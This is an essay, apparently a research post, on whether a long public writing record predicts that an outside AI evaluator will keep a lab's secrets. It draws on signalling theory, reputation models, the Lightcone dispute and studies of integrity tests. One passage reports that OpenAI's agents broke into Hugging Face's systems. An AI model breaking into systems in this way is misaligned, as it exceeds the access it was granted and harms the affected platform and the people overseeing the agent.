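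An organisation also has more to lose. If an Apollo employee leaked OpenAI's training methods, Apollo would risk losing access to every lab, so it has good reason to choose its six people carefully and remind them of the rules. But an employee's interests can differ from the employer's. Someone who plans to leave for a rival lab next year will not face the full consequences of ruining Apollo's reputation. That reputation is also weak evidence that someone who joined last month is trustworthy, because their colleagues earned it by being discreet.

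The labs' main stated worry is that embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors, according to people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. One of them said the measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the visitors and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second measure, if the companies adopted it, applies only to individuals and not to whole organisations. One METR evaluator could then work at Anthropic while a colleague works at OpenAI, which would protect the labs' information only if METR's two teams don't exchange what they learn.

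The researcher with ten years of posts has no such organisation to vouch for her. If she applied to METR, her writing might help her get an interview, and METR would then check her references and train her. By the time she reached Anthropic's offices, her posts would be only a small part of why people there trusted her.

### Do labs choose people they already know?

The objection that labs favour familiar reviewers predates the 2026 agreements. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute for independent research, because they represent too little of the research community and are not independent of the companies' interests. It calls for legal and technical protection for anyone who tests models in good faith, so that such research would depend less on a company's goodwill.

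Embedded evaluation makes the problem harder because no lab can let everyone with good intentions into its offices. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise described evaluators working without uniform rules, with an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Without a common standard, each lab can decide who is qualified.

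METR took part in all three of the arrangements described above. This is consistent with the favouritism objection, but also with the simpler explanation that few organisations can do this work and METR has done it for longer than most. The labs have not published a list of the qualified evaluators who applied or offered to help and how the labs responded, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

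There is better evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. When METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

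A similar argument followed the Redwood researcher's contract with Anthropic. The researcher had asked for as little pay as possible, received no Anthropic shares, and thought that working for an outside employer while having access to the lab's models reduced conflicts of interest. A critic replied that anyone who hopes for access again has a reason to keep quiet about the lab's faults. The researcher disagreed, and the critic concluded that the dispute rested mostly on intuitions. METR and Redwood's later admission partly supports the critic, at least for organisations that want future invitations.

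The labs reply that they have real secrets to protect. This is plausible, and technology companies routinely forbid their contractors to share confidential information. The need for secrecy justifies keeping architecture off limits, checking reports for trade secrets before publication, and turning away people who can't protect what they learn. It is a weaker reason to let a lab choose its own reviewers, because the lab could publish its security requirements and let an independent body choose among the evaluators who meet them. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a lab regards as vital intellectual property may be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. A redaction made for commercial reasons can then also hide a danger.

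More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR partly meet the first two conditions. As late as October 5, Reuters' sources described Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking strict editorial control, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic said the earlier description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. In September OpenAI had published principles under which assessors control their findings and disclose conflicts of interest, while labs may protect sensitive information. As Reuters summarised them, the principles do not cover how a lab should choose an assessor.

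A lab and the public want different things from a trustworthy reviewer. The lab wants someone who will never reveal a training method, while the public wants someone who will reveal a serious danger even if the lab would prefer silence. The same person can do both, but a lab that invites back only the reviewers it found comfortable to work with may gradually lose those who keep trade secrets but speak bluntly about risks. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these reviewers from ones who are discreet about everything.

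## Why might a long public record be a sign of trustworthiness?

A lab could count the researcher's ten years of posts in her favour for four reasons. The posts took effort that an untrustworthy person might not have made. They gave her a reputation, which she presumably wants to keep. They let strangers see how she treats sources, mistakes and promises. And she published them all under one name, which she can't drop without having to rebuild her reputation. These reasons support different conclusions, and most of them have little to do with whether she would keep secrets.

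### What the posts cost her

In economics, a signal is an observable act that carries information about a hidden trait because the act costs less for people who have the trait. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) develops this idea for employers who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

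Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on the education to earn an extra 1, so she doesn't get it. A more productive worker would have to spend only 0.75, so she does. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful. But if it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it.

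The lab therefore has to ask, for each trait it cares about, whether ten years of posting is easier for people who have it. It clearly is for research ability, since someone who understands machine learning can write a good post in a weekend, while someone who doesn't may never manage one. It is also easier for people interested in the field, because ten years of unpaid posts would be very tedious for anyone else.

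A long public record is probably harder to build for a researcher who keeps secrets, because she has to drop some posts and check the rest, whereas a good signal of discretion would be easier for discreet people to produce. Spence noted that signalling costs can fall with one capability and not with another, so a signal may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A lab that brings in a researcher and shows her its secrets is filling both kinds of job.

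Some parts of a public record are good signals of honesty, such as published data and code. Sharing them takes an honest author an afternoon, but it could end the career of someone who invented the numbers.

### Reputation as a bond

Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals, but a researcher who has posted for ten years expects to meet the same readers again. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyzes a similar situation, in which firms promise high quality, customers can't check it before they buy, and no court will enforce the promise. A firm keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler compared spending on a brand name to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

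A reputation works as collateral only if losing it would hurt its owner. In their model, a firm that sells at the ordinary competitive price always cheats, even though every customer will find out, because it earns nothing extra by staying honest. Similarly, a forum user with 20,000 karma but no job, grants or friendships that depend on it has little to lose. Even if her job does depend on her reputation in AI safety, losing that reputation would hurt her much less if she could leave next month for an equally good job at a bank.

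Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers hear about cheating by the next period. A lab may never trace a leak, so the condition for a researcher also needs a chance of detection. If she cared only about her own interests, she would keep a secret as long as:

**gain from a breach < chance of detection × value of the reputation lost**

Suppose a researcher's standing earns her $60,000 a year more than she could make without it, and she has 20 years of work left. At 5 per cent interest, that extra income is worth about $748,000 today. If the lab has a 40 per cent chance of tracing a leak to her, leaking would cost her about $299,000 on average. She would refuse $200,000 for a training recipe but accept $400,000. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost falls to about $75,000, and she would accept either offer.

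The calculation leaves out lawsuits, prison and conscience. Klein and Leffler deliberately assumed that managers place no value on honesty itself, though most people do. The calculation also doesn't apply to carelessness, because someone who accidentally reveals a secret at dinner hasn't weighed the consequences. A valuable reputation gives her a reason to practise discretion, but she may still be bad at it.

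People can also behave well for a long time purely to protect a reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a monopolist facing a series of potential rivals. A "strong" monopolist benefits from fighting a rival that enters its market and a "weak" one loses money on every fight, but the rivals don't know which type they face. If there is even a small chance that the monopolist is strong, a weak one will usually fight too, because giving in once would reveal its weakness to every later rival. In one of the paper's examples, the rivals initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the monopolist is strong, and a weak monopolist would fight every entrant until only four rivals remained.

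This makes it hard to infer character from a long record. As long as both types of monopolist would fight, a fight is no evidence of which type the rivals face, so their estimate that the monopolist is strong would stay at 10 per cent however many early fights they saw. If we replace "strong" with "discreet", a lab could reasonably expect the researcher to keep its secrets while her reputation is worth protecting, but it would not have learned what she would do without that incentive.

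### What readers can see for themselves

A lab can see how a researcher behaves in her own posts without a theory of her incentives. It can check whether she credited a commenter whose idea she used, even though few people would have noticed if she hadn't. If a reader showed that one of her results was wrong, the lab can see whether she put a correction at the top of the post or changed the number without saying so. If she promised a follow-up or lost a public bet, it can check whether she delivered or paid. And if she wrote about a weakness in a public model, it can see whether she left out the prompt that exploited it.

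Most of these are evidence of honesty or reliability. Leaving out the prompt is closer to discretion, since she chose not to share something interesting. But she made that choice at her desk, about information she had found herself, not in conversation about somebody else's secret.

A clean history is also weaker evidence than it might seem. In its published internal secrecy policy, the AI company Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that all of them will. That falls to 21 per cent if each person is 95 per cent reliable, and to 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

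The same arithmetic works for one person who makes 30 promises, if we treat each as a separate test. Suppose the lab finds 30 promises in the researcher's posts and she kept them all. The lab can be fairly confident that she breaks fewer than one promise in ten, because someone who broke one in ten would have only a 4 per cent chance of keeping all 30. But someone who breaks one in a hundred would keep all 30 about three times out of four, and would leak three out of 300 secrets on average. Even this estimate is generous to the researcher, because it assumes that public promises are as hard to keep as secrets and that the lab would have heard about any she broke.

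### Ten years under one name

The bond works only if a person who misbehaves can't start afresh. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm that loses its customers can't return to the same industry under a new name. On the internet, a new name is often free. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, pointed out that people can then misbehave without damaging their reputations. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have reputations of their own. This is hard on honest newcomers, but it makes an old name valuable.

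Our researcher built her reputation years ago and would have to start over if she abandoned her name. The same is true if she writes under a pseudonym. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argued in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that people want a good reputation for their online identities, so the desire for esteem can discipline their behavior online as it does elsewhere. They added that people can use several pseudonyms to show different sides of themselves to audiences with different values. So a lab that sees ten years of careful posts under one name can't tell whether the same person has been passing on gossip under another.

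The other arguments depend on continuity, which makes the reputation hard to replace and means that the observations all concern one identity. Long-running false identities are an exception, because whoever runs one may plan to abandon it. Ten years under one name would add little if the posts gave readers nothing to observe and the name were worth nothing to its owner.

### When she has little left to lose

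Klein and Leffler's bond fails if everyone knows when a firm will close. In its last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers refuse to pay for high quality. That leaves it no future high-quality sales to lose in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the firm will close someday, the bond can still hold.

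Most researchers don't know exactly when their careers will end, but their reputations still lose value as the end approaches. The same can happen to a young researcher who believes that a catastrophe is close. If she puts the chance of one at 20 per cent a year, she has good reason to discount income that she expects in 2040. Using the same figures as before, with a 40 per cent chance of detection:

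| Researcher's situation | Value of reputation today | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of work left | $748,000 | $299,000 |
| 3 years of work left | $163,000 | $65,000 |
| 20 years of work left, 20% chance of catastrophe each year | $191,000 | $76,000 |

The young pessimist has almost as little at stake as someone three years from retirement, and both would now gain by accepting the $200,000. But a person who expects a catastrophe also has less use for money, so she may be no more tempted than anyone else to sell a training recipe. She might still disclose a document on principle, because if she thinks publishing it would make the catastrophe less likely, the gain will seem far larger to her than the loss of her reputation.

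### When readers would applaud

The inequality also assumes that exposure damages her reputation, but the people who gave her that reputation may approve of what she did. Suppose that being caught loses her $300,000 worth of work with labs but brings her $350,000 in grants and job offers from admirers. She ends up $50,000 better off, so if the lab got better at tracing leaks, it could make disclosure more attractive to her.

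A forum researcher gets her karma from other users, who may enjoy reading something that a lab wanted to keep quiet. In mid-2024, Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. Those who signed also had to promise never to reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI had recently been in trouble over similar terms. Habryka said that he was relying on private information he couldn't share, and his comment received 395 karma.

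Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to equity that employees had already earned, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some past agreements had been "unclear on this point".

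Habryka thought the word "unclear" was false, because the agreements he had seen explicitly forbade signatories to mention them. A former employee confirmed that their own agreement had done so and that Anthropic had since released them from it, but suggested that McCandlish might not have known about it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements of this kind. One person who left in June 2023 said they had never been offered such an agreement, and someone who had signed one in 2022 didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly. Another commenter said they had found both clauses in the severance templates that an investor and a law firm supplied to their start-up.

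Nothing in the thread suggests that Habryka broke a promise. But if one of his sources had signed an agreement like this, that person broke it by telling him, and readers gave the resulting comment hundreds of karma points. Readers of the thread can also do some of the direct observation described above. Habryka kept his claim vague to protect his sources, and he added the words "at least some" when readers pointed out that he seemed to mean all employees. This might reassure a prospective source, but it would probably worry a lab with something embarrassing to hide. The lab would still learn more from these comments than from the 395 points.

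### The Lightcone dispute

In November 2025 Habryka faced an accusation about his own handling of sensitive information. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), Mikhail Samin described telling Habryka about another party's plans in the hope that Habryka and that party would coordinate. Samin hadn't realised how bad relations between them were. Shortly after the conversation, he messaged Habryka to ask him not to act on the information except to coordinate.

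Habryka answered seven days later, beginning with "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He said that he wouldn't make the information public but would take it into account in his own plans. He added that people could ask him in advance to keep something confidential, and that he would usually refuse. According to Samin, Habryka also said that he had already told some people. Samin concluded that others should be careful when talking to Habryka. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, Habryka had not used the information to hurt anyone, and said he objected to what Habryka was willing to do.

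Habryka replied that many of the post's claims were false. He had understood Samin to be asking for much more than secrecy, namely a promise never to use the information against the other party's interests, even in his own planning. He didn't see how he could keep such a promise, since he couldn't set aside what he knew when making decisions. He said he had treated the information as sensitive and had done nothing with it that Samin would object to. Samin answered that he had only asked Habryka not to make an effort to use it against the other party.

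In the course of the argument Habryka set out his policy:

- If someone asks for confidentiality first, he decides whether to accept before hearing the information.
- If someone asks afterwards, he agrees if he would have agreed beforehand.
- If he would have refused, the person can offer something to make up for the cost. Otherwise he uses his judgement and tries to respect the person's wishes where that is cheap. He might promise, for example, to discuss the matter only with his team.

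Samin said Habryka had never described this procedure in their original exchange. Habryka conceded that he hadn't described all of it, but said he had explained parts.

Other commenters disagreed about what to conclude. A colleague said that Habryka kept many secrets from them, including some that nobody had explicitly called secret. Someone who had been in several conflicts with him had found him safe to deal with. Another commenter had become slightly more wary of talking in front of him, and thought it would be better if people could easily fix this sort of mistake. One critic argued that a promise like the one Samin wanted needs agreement in advance, because a listener may not think the information is worth the restrictions.

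Samin said he had felt safe because he was talking to someone "so obviously rationalist and high-integrity". He inferred from Habryka's standing in the community how Habryka would treat a secret, which was a mistake whichever of them was right. He would have known to ask first if he had read a description of Habryka's policy on secrets, whereas a higher or lower karma score wouldn't have helped him. Habryka pointed out that he and his colleagues had already written about the downsides of keeping secrets. He gave the example of *Can you keep this confidential?*, in which Raemon asked people not to assume he was keeping anything private unless he had told them so.

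A policy only describes what someone intends to do. It is better evidence when a lab can compare it with what the person has done, as the colleague's comment allows to a small extent. Anyone who wanted to show Habryka an unpublished result would also know from his policy to agree on the terms before he saw it, and that he might decline. He thinks confidentiality has contributed to most of the major failures around him in recent years, so he might decline even if he is good at keeping secrets, perhaps because he takes promises seriously enough to avoid making many.

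### The onion test

Messinger and Critch proposed a test for this kind of openness about secrecy in a post on the EA Forum. They compared a person or organisation to an onion, with more layers visible to people who come closer. The person or organisation passes if each layer "hides but does not mislead about" what lies inside. Someone who says he keeps his health private passes if he turns out to have gout, but fails if he turns out to be dealing cocaine, because nobody could have guessed from the outer layer what sort of thing he was hiding.

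Anthropic's concealed agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company or mentioning the agreements, so an outsider who heard no criticism from a former employee might have concluded that the person had none. When Anthropic allowed people to say that they had signed, outsiders could interpret the silence correctly. Habryka's comment was less misleading than the concealed agreements because he said he was withholding private information.

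The Lightcone dispute is harder to judge. Samin was clearly shocked by what he found in the next layer, which Messinger and Critch would treat as a warning sign. But they also recognised that passing their test depends partly on what other people expect, and several commenters thought Samin's expectations were unusual.

For a lab, the test's main limitation is that it measures honesty about secrets, not the ability to keep them. Someone who warns everyone that he repeats whatever he hears would pass. The test can also conflict with secrecy when the existence of a secret is confidential, as it was for OpenAI's early GPT-4 testers. Messinger herself warned that too much attention to integrity could reveal that someone has a secret.

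A researcher can avoid some of this conflict by describing her habits before she has anything to hide. She might write on her profile that she sometimes sees unpublished work, never says whose or when, and won't answer questions about it. If she first posts this notice on the day she signs an agreement with a lab, attentive readers will guess why. If the notice has been up for eight years, they learn nothing about the lab from it, and the lab can check eight years of her comments to see whether she followed it.

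## Does what people write in public predict how they behave?

No published study appears to have tested whether people with more karma, or with more careful posts, are better at keeping secrets. Such a study would be difficult to run because researchers would have to find several hundred people who had learned secrets, score what each had written beforehand, and count how many secrets each later leaked, including leaks that nobody traced.

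The evidence therefore comes from related settings. Researchers have compared people's attitudes with their later actions, ethics professors' principles with their habits, job applicants' Facebook pages with their performance at work, and answers to honesty questionnaires with misconduct. None of these studies measured confidentiality breaches, so their value to a lab depends on how closely each setting resembles judging a stranger from ten years of posts.

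### What a correlation means for one person

Most of these studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Psychologists call the correlation a validity coefficient when an employer could use the first measure to select people and the second is how those people later behave or perform.

Suppose a lab scores researchers' posts for signs of discretion and picks the higher-scoring of two applicants. If the scores had nothing to do with discretion, the lab would pick the more discreet applicant half the time. The table shows how much better it would do at various correlations, assuming that scores and discretion both follow a bell curve. The last column shows how many leakers would be in the lower-scoring half if 100 out of 5,000 researchers would leak a secret.

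| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is more discreet | Leakers in the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 of 100 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 60 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 78 of 100 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 85 of 100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a lab that rejected the lower half of 5,000 applicants, 100 of whom would leak, would turn away 78 of the leakers and 2,422 people who would have kept its secrets. It would still let in the other 22 leakers. An employer that hires thousands of people can benefit even from a correlation of 0.1, because slightly better odds add up over many hires, but a lab deciding about one researcher has only slightly better odds than a coin toss.

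### From attitudes to acts

*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies that compared people's attitudes with their later behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, held them steadily, and had direct experience of the subject.

A long public record is good evidence of how strongly and consistently a researcher holds her views. For example, a lab can see whether she has firmly defended the same view of secrecy for ten years. Her posts are less likely to show whether she has direct experience of the subject. Even her long-held opinions about non-disclosure agreements are untested if she has never signed one.

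Kraus also found a smaller effect of self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's words and actions to the people one is with. People who do this a lot generally act less consistently with their attitudes. Discretion probably requires some of the same habit, so the researchers who are best at guarding their words may also be the hardest for a lab to judge from their opinions.

The average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behaviour is probably higher than a lab should expect, because Kraus found higher correlations in studies that asked people to report their own behaviour. A lab cares about what a researcher does, whether or not she would admit it. The correlations were also higher when the attitude and the behaviour were equally specific.

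In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) proposed judging whether an attitude matches an act by comparing the action, target, context and time of each. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only if at least the action and the target are the same in both. For example, people's general attitudes to contraception had a correlation of only 0.08 with use of the birth control pill, while a more specific attitude had a correlation of 0.57.

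In a confidentiality breach, the action is disclosing or taking something and the target is information that a lab has asked the person to protect. Here is how four statements from a researcher's posts would compare:

| Statement | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is dangerous." | None | AI in general |
| "AI labs are too secretive." | None | Labs' secrecy |
| "The public should see what labs hide." | Disclosure, by nobody in particular | Labs' secrets |
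| "I would break a confidentiality agreement if a lab hid a serious danger." | Disclosure, by her | The secrets of a lab to which she has made a promise |

The first statement predicts very little about breaches. Someone who believes it might campaign for regulation, refuse to work at a lab, or join one to make its models safer, and might be scrupulous about secrets in all three cases. The last statement matches on both action and target, so a lab has reason to take it seriously. But it also has a condition, and if the lab never hides a serious danger, the statement gives no reason to expect a breach. (Whether strong convictions lead to breaches is a question on which research about whistleblowers and spies has more to offer.)

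Even a specific attitude may not predict behaviour when circumstances make it hard to act on. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies and found that attitudes predicted behaviour less well when people felt social pressure or thought the behaviour was difficult. When both were at average levels, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.41.

Raemon's account of his own leaks makes keeping a secret sound like a difficult skill, and a researcher's friends may press her for news while her lab expects silence. Someone who sincerely believes in confidentiality may therefore give something away at dinner. Likewise, a researcher who has written that she would go public may well keep quiet when the time comes, because she would face lawyers, angry colleagues and the loss of her job.

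### Do ethics professors behave better?

Many people in AI safety write a lot about honesty, promises and the public good. A lab might reasonably suppose that someone who thinks so carefully about right and wrong behaves better than average. Professional ethicists are a useful test of this, since they think and write about morality for a living.

In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects at universities in five American states. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails, and checked some answers against records or their own tests. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight.

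The ethicists did have stricter opinions on some subjects. For instance, 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of those outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. More of the ethicists said they ate none at all, though, at 27 per cent compared with 13 per cent.

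The email test is closer to a lab's problem, because it compares what people claimed about themselves with what they did when they didn't know anyone was checking. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors up to three messages that appeared to come from students. The share of student emails that professors said they answered correlated only weakly (0.14) with their replies to these messages. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three messages, 31 per cent answered all three. The test may have been a little harsh, since some professors said afterwards that they took "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised. But the professors' moral opinions were no better a guide than their claims. Those who thought it wrong to ignore students' emails answered 63 per cent of the messages, compared with 61 per cent for the rest.

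Schwitzgebel and Rust counted philosophers' survey answers that looked suspicious, such as claiming to belong to the American Philosophical Association when they weren't on its membership list. Philosophers with at least two suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys somewhat more strongly than the others did. The difference was small, and an honest person could give an answer that looked suspicious, but the result is still a reason not to give a researcher much credit for an eloquent post about the importance of honesty.

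Across all the subjects, the correlation between the professors' moral attitudes and their behaviour was between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the group and how it was calculated, or roughly half of Kraus's average.

The results on voting are more encouraging for a lab. The three groups voted about equally often, but the correlation between how good they thought voting was and how often they voted, according to state records, was 0.36 among ethicists and 0.01 among professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust thought the simplest explanation was that ethicists adjust their opinions to suit what they already do. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that moral reflection improves people, but a lab only wants to predict behaviour, and opinions that people have fitted to their habits can help it do that. A detailed policy on secrets, like the one Habryka set out in the Lightcone dispute,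 might therefore be informative even if writing it didn't change its author's behaviour. On charity, though, the link between attitudes and reported giving was weakest among the ethicists.

A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of subjects. The exception was meat. The ethicists held stricter views on eating it and reported eating less. Schwitzgebel and Rust had earlier found that environmental ethicists left less rubbish in their meeting rooms at philosophy conferences. Ajzen and Fishbein's rule may explain both exceptions, since vegetarianism and litter are very specific moral subjects. If so, a researcher's posts about how to treat other people's unpublished results would be better evidence than her posts about ethics in general.

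Most of the behaviour in these surveys was minor and had small consequences. An unanswered email wouldn't end a career, and none of the professors had promised the researchers anything. Schwitzgebel's finding that ethics books appeared to go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books is the closest evidence of a breach, but students could have taken many of them. The surveys also compare whole groups, which makes them weak evidence about what an individual's own statements reveal. They are still good evidence against trusting someone because she thinks hard about ethics.

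### Recruiters and Facebook pages

An employer who looks up an applicant online does almost what the lab does with our researcher, though the pages are usually less serious. In *Social Media for Selection?*, Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016) tested whether recruiters' judgments of such pages predict job performance. They saved the Facebook pages of 416 students at an American university who were about to look for jobs. Eighty-six recruiters, who averaged more than six years' experience, each read about five students' pages and rated the students' suitability for employment and ten qualities, including dependability and integrity. About a year later, the supervisors of 142 of the students rated their work.

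The recruiters' overall ratings did not predict how well the students performed, whether they intended to leave, or whether they had left. The correlation between rated suitability and overall performance was −0.08 after the researchers allowed for imprecise measurement, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.09. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely, though a tiny positive one is possible. The students' test scores and confidence in their own abilities both modestly predicted their performance, so it was not simply unpredictable.

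The most relevant result for a lab concerns the combined score that experienced recruiters gave students for work ethic, dependability, integrity and maturity, based on the students' Facebook pages. Students with higher scores later received slightly *lower* ratings from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.21. This may be partly chance, since the study tested many pairs of measures, but it doesn't suggest that the recruiters could recognise a dependable person from her Facebook page.

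Perhaps the recruiters needed better instructions. In *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) trained 42 recruiters for 20 minutes and told them to take notes and ignore irrelevant information. Two of these recruiters read each job seeker's page for 15 minutes and rated five qualities, including integrity, on scales with examples of high and low scores. Another 18 recruiters rated the same 81 job seekers as they saw fit.

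The training didn't help. Neither group's ratings predicted how well people did their assigned tasks, with correlations of −0.06 for the trained recruiters and 0.07 for the others. The trained recruiters' ratings also correlated at −0.22 with helpfulness beyond assigned tasks. Pairs of trained recruiters often disagreed about the same person, and a recruiter who gave someone a high mark for one quality tended to give high marks for the others. Their five scores seem to have mostly reflected one general impression. Forum readers may likewise assume that a researcher who writes well is also discreet.

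The 81 job seekers were a subset of the students in the earlier study, with the same supervisors' ratings, so this result shouldn't be counted as a second, independent failure. A sample of 81 is also small enough to miss a modest correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what had influenced the recruiters in the earlier study. Good writing, education and work-related training raised a student's rating. Women, older students and people in relationships also received higher ratings. Swearing, alcohol, drugs, sexual content and mentions of religious beliefs lowered a student's rating. American employment law usually forbids employers to consider some of these facts. The recruiters were evidently responding mostly to things on the pages that had little to do with how well the students would work.

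Even bad behaviour that people display online may not predict misconduct at work. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Becton and others, who searched 146 undergraduates' Facebook pages for offensive language and signs of drinking or drug use. About half the pages contained swearing and 58 per cent showed some substance use, but neither was related to the students' self-reported misconduct at work.

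A lab reading ten years of a researcher's technical posts has far more relevant material than the recruiters had, because students write their Facebook pages for friends and say very little about work. The lab still has to work out which parts of the material matter, as the recruiters did. Checking its judgments is also harder, because a count of someone's leaks is harder to get than supervisors' ratings of performance. Unless the lab keeps track of how its guesses about researchers turn out, its staff could trust worthless impressions for years without finding out.

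Zhang and colleagues suggested that software might do better than people, because it can read everything and doesn't get tired or jump to conclusions. Some programs have shown promise at estimating personality from social media. But personality is only indirect evidence of how someone will behave. Suppose a program's estimate of how conscientious people are has a correlation of 0.4 with their true conscientiousness, which in turn has a correlation of 0.2 with keeping secrets. If the estimate has no other connection to secrecy, its correlation with keeping secrets is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. A program could therefore be good at estimating personality and still predict who will keep secrets little better than chance.

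### How well do tests of honesty work?

Employers have long used questionnaires called integrity tests to identify applicants who are likely to steal or break rules. Some ask directly about theft and past dishonesty, and others ask about related traits such as dependability. These tests are a useful comparison for a researcher's public writing because they are designed to measure trustworthiness and employers can compare the scores with later conduct.

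Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, combined 665 validity coefficients and concluded that the tests work well. Critics worried that the research on integrity tests relied heavily on unpublished data from the companies that sold them. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, applied stricter rules about which studies to include, and arrived at much lower figures for some outcomes. The main results, after statistical corrections that generally raise the raw correlations, were:

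| Analysis | What the tests predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues, 1993 | Supervisors' ratings of job performance | 0.41 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012 | Misconduct that employees admitted | 0.42 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012 | Misconduct that other people reported | 0.11 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012 | Misconduct in employers' records | 0.15 |

The first two figures don't corroborate each other, because one is about doing a job well and the other is about admitting to misconduct. The gap between the second figure and the last two matters more to a lab. It probably arises partly because the same person fills in both forms, so the correlation partly measures frankness. Someone who admits on the test that she once took money from a till may also admit to misconduct in a later survey, while someone who lies on the test may lie in the survey too.

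On the other hand, records and colleagues miss misconduct that nobody noticed. If half the thieves in a company are never caught, the records list them as honest, and even a very good test will seem wrong about them. The true correlation with misconduct may therefore lie between 0.11 and 0.42. A lab that tried to test its own judgement of researchers would have the same difficulty, since it would know only about the leaks it had traced.

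The two research groups also disagreed about methods. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not really integrity tests. *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), a reply by Van Iddekinge's group, reports that only about 30 per cent of the studies from 1993 that they could obtain met their inclusion rules. The two sides were therefore largely averaging different studies. Stricter rules guard against flattering data but leave fewer studies, so neither choice is obviously right.

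According to *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report, studies that measure honesty and misconduct at the same time may overestimate how well a test would predict applicants' future conduct. A lab could make the same mistake if it looked through the old posts of a researcher it already knew had leaked something, because signs that seem obvious afterwards may be just as common in the posts of people who never leaked anything.

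The report also found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone. Disruptive behaviour includes absence and breaches of discipline, which are common enough for a pattern to show. Confidentiality breaches are at least as narrow a category as theft, so a lab should expect any general measure of character to predict ordinary misbehaviour better than it predicts those breaches.

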